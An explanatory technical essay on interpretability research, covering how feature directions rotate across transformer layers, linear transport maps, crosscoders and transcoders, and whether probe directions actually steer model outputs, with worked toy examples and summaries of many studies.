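In the *DiscoLoop* experiments, a looped model computed the right intermediate answer in its first pass, but in a form the second pass could not use. A similar problem can arise between any two layers of an ordinary model. A researcher who finds a direction for "France" at layer 10 needs to know whether that direction still represents France at layer 15 and, if not, whether some rule connects the old direction to the new one.

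### A feature that rotates by 20 degrees per layer

Suppose a feature has length 1, points along (1, 0) at layer 10, and turns by 20 degrees in each later layer. A fixed detector takes the dot product with (1, 0) and reports the feature if the result is above 0.5, halfway between the layer 10 values for an absent feature (0) and a present one (1). Other features add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

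| Layer | Angle | Average dot product | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0° | 1.00 | 99% |
| 11 | 20° | 0.94 | 99% |
| 12 | 40° | 0.77 | 91% |
| 13 | 60° | 0.50 | 50% |
| 14 | 80° | 0.17 | 5% |
| 15 | 100° | −0.17 | Under 0.1% |

The fixed detector misses half the cases by layer 13 and nearly all of them by layer 14, although the feature is as strong as before. A detector that turned with the feature, by 20 degrees per layer, would still find 99% of them. Comparing only neighbouring layers would hide the problem, because their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

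The old direction can still work even when the similarity is low. Blocks can only add to the residual stream, so a block rotates the feature from (1, 0) to (0.94, 0.34) by adding (−0.06, 0.34), which erases a little of the original. If a block instead adds (0, 3), the feature becomes (1, 3). Its cosine similarity to (1, 0) is only 0.32, but the dot product is still 1, so the fixed detector works as well as before on the unnormalised stream.

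### Activation Transport Operators

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, tested whether a single linear rule can predict a feature from an earlier layer. They used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 entries in its residual stream. From the vectors at 250,000 token positions, they fitted maps of the form

$$\hat v_{l+k} = T\,v_l + b$$

where $v_l$ is the vector at layer $l$, $\hat v_{l+k}$ is the predicted vector at the same token $k$ layers later, and $T$ and $b$ are a matrix and a constant vector. They fitted a separate map for each pair of layers.

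To score a map, they took feature directions from sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the later layer. For a feature with direction $d_f$, they compared the real value $d_f \cdot v_{l+k}$ with the predicted value $d_f \cdot \hat v_{l+k}$. An $R^2$ of 0.95 means that the map accounts for 95% of the variation in the real value. They used only tokens where the feature was active, so the score measures how well the map predicts the feature's strength, not how well it predicts when the feature is absent.

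Szablewski and Masiak interpret a high score as a sign that the model carried the feature from the earlier layer, and a low score as a sign that later layers computed it anew. For target layer 10, many features scored above 0.95 with gaps of one and four layers. Scores fell over longer gaps and were generally lower for later target layers, even with short gaps. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that the residual stream fills up, so later layers delete old information to make room for new features. But each target layer has its own set of features, so some of the difference between target layers may come from which features they tested.

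A high score also does not prove that a feature was carried over from an earlier layer. If a later layer forms a new feature by adding the features for "France" and "capital city", a linear map can predict the new feature perfectly from those two. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their method therefore undercounts newly computed features.

The main limit is that the maps link each token only to itself. In "Aunt Sally", a previous-token head copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The earlier vector at "Sally" doesn't contain this information, so the map can't predict it, and the copied feature would count as newly computed. This could explain some of the weaker transport in later layers. Maps that also read from the positions a head attends to could separate copied features from newly computed ones, but Szablewski and Masiak leave these to future work.

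### The ceiling on linear transport

A low score could also mean that the fitted map is poor. To check this, Szablewski and Masiak calculated the best possible score for any linear map, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a direction in each layer such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next best pair, and so on. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair $i$ and $d$ is the number of entries in the stream, the highest possible $R^2$ for a map limited to $r$ independent directions is

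$$R^2_{\text{ceiling}}(r) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i^2$$

after rescaling the later layer so that every direction varies equally. Transport efficiency is the map's own $R^2$, measured in the same way, divided by this ceiling. They also estimated how many dimensions take part in the transport:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

For example, a stream with two entries and correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 has a ceiling of 0.41 with one direction and 0.53 with both. Its effective dimension is 1.56.

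| Gap before layer 10 | Effective dimension | Share of the stream's 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 layers | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 layers | 1,291 | 56% |

These numbers measure how evenly the correlation is spread, not how strong it is. If both correlations in the small example were 0.1, the effective dimension would rise to 2, but the ceiling would be only 0.01. So the table doesn't show that 56% of the information survives ten layers. Efficiency adds some evidence, since with a gap of one layer it kept rising until the map used nearly every direction, while with gaps of seven and ten it levelled off earlier and at a lower value.

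### Replacing the real vectors with predicted ones

Szablewski and Masiak also inserted the predicted vectors into the model and measured its perplexity. They compared the damage with the maximum, which they got by setting the vectors to zero. When they replaced five positions in 256-token texts, the damage was below 1.2% of the maximum for gaps shorter than five layers and 7.1% for a gap of ten. Replacing every position caused an increase of at most 13.5%.

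They call the increases marginal, but the maximum is very high. They report a log-perplexity of 12.4529 when every vector is set to zero. That is the natural logarithm of 256,000, the size of Gemma 2's vocabulary, so the model is then guessing evenly among all its tokens. If the 13.5% is also a share of the maximum damage, a model with a normal log-perplexity of 3 would go up to 4.28, multiplying its perplexity by about 3.6. The five-position test is also lenient, because later layers can still read the real vectors at the other 251 positions.

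For target layer 21, the average score fell until the gap reached ten layers, then rose as the gap grew further. Szablewski and Masiak leave the explanation for later work. Some features may depend mainly on which token is at the position, and very early layers may encode the token in a form that a linear map can read more easily. The rise could also come from the scoring, because the average leaves out features with an $R^2$ below −1. If more features scored that low at long gaps, leaving them out would raise the average there.

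### How much of the linearity is the residual connection

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found that adjacent layers are nearly linear maps of each other in models including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM. They centred the vectors from two layers, rescaled each set to a total squared length of 1, and looked for the matrix that best turns one set into the other:

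$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|^2$$

The scores were around 0.99. But when they subtracted the earlier vectors, leaving only what each layer adds, the scores dropped considerably.

The residual connection explains much of this. Suppose a layer's addition is a tenth as long as the existing vector and unrelated to it. Copying the old vector then leaves about 1% of the squared length unexplained, so the score is 0.99 even though no linear map can predict what the layer added. Twenty such layers would lower the score between the first and last vectors to about 0.82, because the unpredictable parts add up. The score is also an average, and in some layers of OPT-1.3B a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest.

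This also matters for transport operators, since a feature can score above 0.95 over a short gap between layers simply because no block changed it. Such a feature still counts as carried along, but Szablewski and Masiak didn't compare their operators with copying the features unchanged, so we can't tell how many features needed one.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is also a fitted linear map between layers, but its target is always the last layer. For each layer $\ell$, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, then apply the logit lens to the result:

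$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The map can therefore discard any feature that doesn't affect the next token. It may also learn what later layers usually do with a certain kind of vector, so a good prediction doesn't show that the model had already computed that answer by layer $\ell$.

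*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* calls the change in format between layers representational drift. In Pythia 12B, layers that were farther apart had less similar patterns of which entries vary together, once two extreme entries that appear at layer 4 were left out. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small increase in error. The increase was larger where the patterns were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the increase and the similarity, so a map can't be reused across the whole model.

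### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the vectors from all layers, mainly in Pythia models, rather than fitting maps between layers. For any one token, most features were active at a single layer, but that layer differed between tokens. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

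The variance of the layers where a feature is active measures how widely the feature is spread across depth. For a typical feature, the variance over all tokens was 54–88% of the variance for all features together, so most features appeared at many depths. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the feature's own variance over all tokens. A feature would show this pattern if, for example, it were active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another.

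Rotation could produce this result, because the autoencoder uses the same directions at every layer. It might describe the rotating feature from the example with one dictionary entry at layers 10 to 12 and another at layers 13 to 15. To test this, Lawson and colleagues first translated each layer's vectors with the tuned lens. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained. This suggests that rotation isn't the whole explanation, although the tuned lens may not line up features that matter little for predicting the next token. The autoencoder also keeps only the 32 strongest features per vector, so a feature can disappear because others have grown.

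A crosscoder allows for rotation by giving each feature a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one list of strengths $z$ from all layers and use it to rebuild each layer's vector:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_\ell = D_\ell z + c_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are that layer's encoder and decoder, and $b$ and $c_\ell$ are constants. The rotating feature would need only one entry in $z$, and six decoders would store its six directions.

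In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but drifted substantially even where the feature stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that feed-forward blocks move many features to a different direction without changing their content. Jermyn and colleagues found similar overlap between layers in attention. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on each layer separately, with the same error.

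A crosscoder feature can look more persistent across layers than it is. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers each and measured how evenly a feature depends on those layers. They divided the feature's total dependence by its largest dependence on any one layer, which gives 1 if it depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. The average was above 7 when they measured dependence by the length of the decoder directions, but only about 2 when they zeroed one layer's input at a time and measured the change in the feature's strength. A long decoder direction shows that the feature helps to predict a layer's vector, but not that the crosscoder detects the feature there.

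Their own version shares weights between layers and hides random layers during training. It roughly doubled the second figure and cut reconstruction error by 25–50%. The lower error is encouraging, but hiding layers directly rewards features that spread across layers, so the higher figure isn't independent evidence that the model stores features that way.

### Errors that build up across layers

A cross-layer transcoder also imitates the model's computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the feed-forward block there and in every later layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with these predictions. With the largest transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the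 original model was more than 80% confident.

Small errors build up because the residual stream keeps whatever a block writes. If 16 replaced blocks each add an error of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the combined error has length 4. Each later block also reads a stream that already contains errors, which can make its own output less accurate.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure each block's error and add it back as a constant, so the output matches the original exactly. These constants have no inputs in an attribution graph, so influence can't be traced back past them. If 80% of each feature's input comes from other features and 20% from errors, only 33% of the influence can still be traced after five steps.

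Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to add attention to the graphs. They replaced successive attention layers with learned features, and errors accumulated until the unexplained remainders dominated the attributions. So they chose residual-stream autoencoders instead. These also make errors, but each autoencoder starts from the real vector, so errors from earlier layers don't carry over.

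A dictionary can also reproduce a model's output without reproducing the steps that led to it. Suppose feature A produces B in layer 2, and B produces C in layer 3. A cross-layer transcoder can let A write the outputs for both layers directly, which makes two steps look like one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true steps are known, and finds that the usual penalty on active features can encourage this error. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. The risk is greatest for questions about depth, such as whether a model performed two lookups in sequence.

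### How long features persist

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers. They counted a feature as lost if no feature in the next layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 to it.

| Step | Features lost in GPT-2 small | Features lost in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
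| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later steps | About 30–40% | Under 5% |

The break after layer 0 is clear in both models. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 mostly represents individual tokens, before attention brings in information from other positions. The figures for later layers are less certain. A similarity of 0.3 allows an angle of 73 degrees, so the rotating feature would pass all of these tests. When Cho and colleagues compared the 50 strongest directions in each dictionary, the order of the models reversed, with an average similarity of more than 0.9 in later layers of GPT-2 small and about 0.5 in those of Gemma.

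*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) also matches features by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. It describes an alternative, from previous work on transcoders, that multiplies the earlier layer's decoder by the later layer's encoder to estimate how strongly each earlier feature would activate each later one. This reflects the later feature's response more closely than cosine similarity does.

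Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, through 29 models. At each layer, a concept's direction was the difference between the average vectors for sentences that express it and matched sentences that don't. Henry then divided the layers into zones, each containing a peak in how well the two groups of sentences separate. A concept's directions at the start and end of a zone had a mean cosine similarity of 0.285, equivalent to an angle of 73 degrees. If the direction hadn't changed, estimation error would have lowered the similarity only to about 0.970. Between a zone's last layer and the next layer, if there was one, the similarity averaged 0.828.

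This is good evidence that the measured directions change, but not that the old ones stop working. The feature that went from (1, 0) to (1, 3) would also give a low similarity. Henry uses the absolute value of each cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no change. Henry also doesn't measure whether a direction lasts until the output. In the paper's second version, Henry withdrew several claims from the first. For example, a test at matched depths found no advantage in using the layer just after a zone.

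The directions researchers add to a model to steer its behaviour also change from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that, in models with 28 to 34 layers, a direction in one layer was nearly at right angles to its counterpart in a distant layer. The exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a similarity of 0.4–0.5 over 14 to 16 layers. The paper recommends comparing two directions within the same layer. If both turn by 20 degrees per layer, the angle between them stays the same, but averaging each one over many layers before comparing them would lose this relationship.

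A map between layers can also preserve a specific feature even when it matches the layers poorly overall. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fitted maps between layers in three architectures, and all of them weakened as the layers got further apart. One map across 39 layers failed every overall test, but on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it still carried "Italy" to the later layer as the top-ranked concept. Another map scored better overall but lost "Italy", so a map's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it preserves a particular feature.

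## When a linear direction stops controlling the output

A feature can last through many layers and stay easy to detect without affecting the model's answer. Saying that a model "represents something linearly" can therefore mean either that a linear probe can detect the property in a layer's vectors, or that the model uses the property's direction, so that moving a vector along it changes the output in the expected way. Researchers often cite the linear representation hypothesis in support of both claims.

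### One model, one layer, one feature, one dataset

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found only five papers that used the term by the end of 2022, but 447 from 2025 alone. Most work relies on a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear. No experiment can refute this version, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out that others are linear. The strong version, that all features are linear, has several counterexamples.

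They propose testing one claim at a time, for a fixed model, layer $\ell$, feature $f$ and dataset $D$. The model represents the feature linearly at that layer if some matrix $W$ and constant vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{loss}\big(Wh_\ell(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the layer's vector for input $x$, $y_f(x)$ is the feature's true value and $\varepsilon$ is the error the researcher will accept. If each wrong answer costs 1 and each right answer 0, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires a linear probe with at least 95% accuracy. The second part of the definition concerns use. The model uses the representation if a specified edit to $h_\ell(x)$ produces the corresponding change in its output.

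A direction can predict a property of the input without affecting the output. Suppose a layer's vector is (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones, and later layers use only the second entry. A probe that reads only the first entry classifies every statement correctly, but changing that entry from 1 to −1 doesn't change the output.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but adding its direction at the position where the model answers had no clear effect. In episodes with a rival, the model answered truthfully 21.4% to 22.6% of the time across an eightfold range of edit strengths, compared with about 20% without the edit. These edits were small, so larger ones might have worked. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations behind a probe for truthful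 and deceptive answers into features, then edited groups of those features. Many features with a large weight in the probe correlated with the behaviour but did not cause it.

### Digit directions in Llama 3 8B

In three-digit addition, the last position of Llama 3 8B has all the information it needs for the answer after layer 17, the routing boundary. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) found that probes could read the digits of the sum almost perfectly in the deeper layers of the instruction-tuned version. Yan's later study, which located the boundary, tested whether directions for individual digits also control the answer.

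Each direction depends on a digit's value $v$ and on a context $c$. For the tens digit of the answer, the context is the hundreds digit. For the ones digit, it is the last digit of the sum of the two tens digits, before any carry. At each layer, the direction is a difference between two averages of the last position's vector:

$$u_\ell^{(c,v)} = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid c,\, v) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid c,\, \text{not } v)$$

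When the hundreds digit is 4, the direction for a tens digit of 5 is the average vector for sums from 450 to 459 minus the average for all other sums in the 400s. Yan rescales this direction to length 1 and calls it $\hat u$.

Suppose the right answer is 423 and the aim is to make the model answer 453. The edit removes the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adds the one for 5, both from the context of a hundreds digit of 4:

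$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \beta\,\hat u_\ell^{(4,2)} + \alpha\,\hat u_\ell^{(4,5)}$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. Yan chose the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small set of examples at each layer and kept them fixed for the main test. Only an answer of exactly 453 counts as a success, so the edit also has to leave the 4 and the 3 unchanged.

The main question is whether a direction from one context works in another, for example whether the tens-digit directions from numbers in the 700s can turn 423 into 453.

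| Directions used | Success after the routing boundary |
|---|---|
| From the same context | Highest, and the benchmark for the others |
| From another context, unchanged | Collapses |
| From another context, after a learned rotation | Recovers most of the way to the benchmark |
| From another context, after a rotation learned for the wrong context | Doesn't recover |
| From another context, after a random rotation | Doesn't recover |

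In layers 24 to 26, unrotated directions from another context did much worse as the difference between the old and new values grew. Rotated directions stayed close to the benchmark at every difference, and random rotations stayed near chance. A test limited to small changes, such as from 2 to 3, would therefore make unrotated directions seem to transfer between contexts better than they do.

The directions for the same value in different contexts also become less similar with depth. For the sum of the two ones digits, their average cosine similarity fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.81 at layer 20 and 0.59 at layer 23. After rotation, the average rounded to 1.00 at all three layers. The answer is a single token in this model, so one possible reason is that late layers move the vector towards the token "453" as a whole rather than towards a separate 4, 5 and 3.

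### What the rotation shows

A two-dimensional example shows how an edit can fail in a new context. Suppose that in context A the digit 2 points along (1, 0) and the digit 5 along (0, 1), and that in context B both have turned by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Context A's edit for changing a 2 into a 5 subtracts (1, 0) and adds (0, 1). Applied to context B's vector for 2, it gives (−1, 2). The dot product of this result with context B's direction for 2 is 2, up from 1 before the edit, and with the direction for 5 it is only 1, so the edit has strengthened the digit it should have removed. If the edit is also rotated by 90 degrees, it subtracts (0, 1) and adds (−1, 0), which gives (−1, 0), context B's vector for 5.

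To find the rotation, Yan stacks the directions for all values in each context as the rows of a matrix, keeps only the few dimensions they occupy, and solves

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\|\Phi_A R - \Phi_B\|$$

where $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the two matrices. The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so $R$ can't change the angle between any two digits. A nearly perfect fit therefore means that the digits keep almost the same arrangement relative to one another, while the whole arrangement turns from one context to the next.

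This is strong evidence of a regular structure, but Yan fits the rotation using the new context's own directions, so it can't supply an edit for a context that nobody has measured. A harder test would be to fit the rotation without one of the digits, then use it to predict that digit's direction. Rewording the prompt can also make edits less effective. Edits using directions learned from "Calculate: 412+231 = " and similar prompts worked about as well on two paraphrases but much worse on a third.

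The case also explains why it is easier to read a digit from the vector than to edit it. A probe needs only one direction along which the digits differ in every context, and directions with cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.9 have enough in common for that. An edit has to move the vector to a point from which later layers will produce one particular number. Simple vector addition does this well for sums in the 400s, but no single pair of directions does it well across all sums.

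### Black and white, or mine and yours

The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of context. OthelloGPT is a small 8-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the model's internal vectors, while linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence against linear representation.

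Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed only the labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Their probes classified each square as holding the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the layers, on 1,000 games not used to train the new probes.

| Probe | Lowest | Highest |
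|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained model | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game scores 61.8%, so the linear probe for colours began only slightly better than this baseline.

The difference arises because the players alternate. If a direction has the value 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black piece scores 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so its average is 0. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply this score by a value representing whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

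Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a direction to the residual stream to change the owner of one piece, and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of the earlier nonlinear method. This is some of the best evidence that a direction can control a computation, but it doesn't show at which depth this happens, because they made the edit at every layer. The model also doesn't always need the complete board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules work when few squares are empty.

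### The best layers for reading and steering

Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues list several studies in which probing and steering for properties such as sentiment and political perspective both worked best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, layer 15 was best for a group of behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness.

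The best layer for probing can differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, the probes did best at layer 27 and steering was most effective at layer 20. Across the three models, the best steering layer was at a relative depth of 0.48 to 0.74, while the best probing layer ranged from 0.29 to 1.00.

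Their headline figure, that steering in the middle and late layers is about 26 times as effective as at the best probing layer, exaggerates the difference because it compares editing four layers at once with editing only layer 27. Editing the four layers raised the measured probability of joy in the model's text by 0.55, while editing layer 27 raised it by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Editing layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The small effect at layer 27 is also unsurprising, since no attention or feed-forward block follows it to act on the change.

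Single-layer edits can also fade. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at one early layer changed the probe readings at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model behaved as before. When steering was applied over a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. The paper suggests that the model repairs the disturbance, much as other attention heads can compensate when one is ablated.

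At the other extreme, a probe may do equally well at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe trained to tell two tasks apart in Chameleon-7B. It was 100% accurate at all 32 layers because the tasks use different words, but layer 5 had the strongest causal effect.

### Facts that steer only in late layers

For single-token facts, steering can fail in the middle layers but work in later ones. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to steer the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B from answering "London" to answering "Paris". The edit had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". On other facts and simple sums, steering in the early layers had no effect, even though a trained linear classifier exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer.

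Billa found that the logit lens predicts steering success much better than a trained probe does. In each of five models, the lens's peak accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 two-way distinctions. The lens applies the model's own unembedding, so high accuracy means the distinction already lies along directions that affect the next token's logits. Part of the correlation is trivial, because distinctions that the lens never detects also tend to be ones that can't be steered. Without those distinctions, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

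When the lens fails at a layer but a small neural network succeeds, the information may still be encoded linearly, in a direction that the unembedding doesn't read. The lens tests only one fixed linear map, and the trained classifier's high scores suggest that other linear maps can separate at least some of the same answers. Billa interprets these layers as evidence of nonlinear encoding, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

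The results for facts and emotions probably differ because the experiments measured success differently. Billa measured the probability of one token, which depends directly on the unembedding. Wang and colleagues scored the tone of up to 80 generated tokens, and it may take several later layers to turn a change of tone into suitable words.

These results also support a more modest version of the linear view, in which steering works for many features over a useful range of layers, and a measurement that takes little compute can often predict where. Billa also cites Anthropic researchers who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues similarly call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

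### Why the proofs cover only the last layer

Proofs of the hypothesis apply to the model's last step, where the dot product of the final vector $h_L$ and a token's unembedding vector $w$ gives that token's logit. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is then $h_L \cdot (w_{\text{king}} - w_{\text{queen}})$, which is linear in $h_L$. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h_L$ changes this log ratio by exactly $\delta \cdot (w_{\text{king}} - w_{\text{queen}})$, whatever the rest of the text was. The proofs don't show which directions the model uses in its middle layers.

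An edit at layer 15 of 32 has to pass through 17 more layers of attention and feed-forward blocks, which can amplify, rotate or cancel it depending on the context. Lee and colleagues point out that the experiments fit the theory badly, and nobody has yet explained why. The proofs cover the last layer but not the middle layers, yet linear features are often clearest in the middle layers, and several of the known nonlinear features come from the last layer.

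### Circles, spirals and rare facts

Some features have a shape that no single direction can describe. Lee and colleagues' examples include circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B.

Values arranged in a circle can be easy to read with a linear classifier but hard to edit by adding a vector. Suppose a model places spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). A linear classifier can separate all four seasons. Adding (−1, 1) moves spring to summer, but adding the same vector to autumn gives (−2, 1), which is far from winter. A 90-degree counterclockwise rotation moves every season to the next.

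Finding a nonlinear feature, such as a circle, doesn't prove that the model computes with it either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model arranges the months in a circle, but instead of moving around it to answer, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* locates a mechanism in layer 18 that the model uses for both ordinary sums and questions about days and months.

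How often a fact appears in training also seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, tested whether one linear map could turn the vector for a subject at a middle layer into the final vector for the related object:

$$h_L(\text{object}) \approx W h_\ell(\text{subject}) + b$$

In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linear maps worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals. They failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the model knew both kinds of fact well, so a linear map's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linearity is still unknown.

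### Averages that hide disagreement

A common way to get a steering vector is to take pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and average the differences between their internal vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied why this works for some behaviours and not others, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the average direction.

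The average alone doesn't show how well a steering vector describes a behaviour. The differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3), so both pairs give the same steering vector. But the differences in the first pair each have a cosine similarity of 0.995 to that vector, while those in the second pair each have only 0.32, so the vector describes the second behaviour poorly.

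Braun concludes that steering fails when one direction is too simple for the behaviour. This is plausible, but noisy examples or a dataset that mixes several behaviours would also lower the agreement. In the experiments with different prompts, seven wordings of the training examples gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions steered about equally well overall. A direction that works is therefore not necessarily the only one for that behaviour.

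### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction's meaning can even change within one text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, using basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The training examples included prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the direction wouldn't simply follow whichever answer the model was about to give. They then measured

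$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the false answers higher.

After a scripted conversation in which the model made extravagant claims about chakras, the margin became negative for chakra questions but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The margin reversed at nearly every layer where the probe worked at all, so choosing another layer wouldn't have avoided the problem.

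Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a separate direction, taken from the token before the answer, that normally pushes it towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, this direction pushed the model towards "no", but after a conversation about machine consciousness it still pushed the model towards "yes".

The researchers suggest that the model is playing a role, and that the direction follows what is true for that role. Two findings support this. When the model argued both sides of a debate, the margin switched back and forth with the side it was arguing, and plainly fictional stories had much less effect than conversations. On this view, the direction still carries information, but "factual" is the wrong name for it outside the contexts where the researchers fitted it.

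### Tests for a claim about one layer

These cases suggest five tests for a claim that a model uses a linear feature at a given layer.

1. **Held-out reading.** The probe should work on new examples, preferably with different words from those in its training set. Otherwise it may only detect vocabulary, as in Chameleon.

2. **A control task.** Barez and colleagues recommend reporting selectivity, the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control. With 95% on one and 90% on the other, the high score says little about the feature.

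3. **Intervention.** One option is to remove the probe's direction $w$ from the vector, a method known as amnesic probing:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Removing the direction $w$ from an activation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) if $w$ is (1, 0). If the behaviour persists, another direction may carry the same information, so researchers should also try inserting the feature where it was absent. Making changes of the same size in random directions shows how much of any effect comes from disturbing the model.

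4. **Transfer to new contexts.** The same edit, at the same strength, should work with other values, wordings and points in a conversation. If it fails, the claim may still hold for a narrower dataset, as it does for tens digits within the 400s.

5. **A nonlinear alternative.** A small nonlinear probe can reveal information that a linear one misses, but a powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the vector. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that sufficiently complex maps can match even an untrained network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice. Comparing edits is safer. For a feature that might be circular, a researcher can add a fixed vector in one run and rotate the original vector in another, then see which produces the right answer for values that played no part in fitting either edit.
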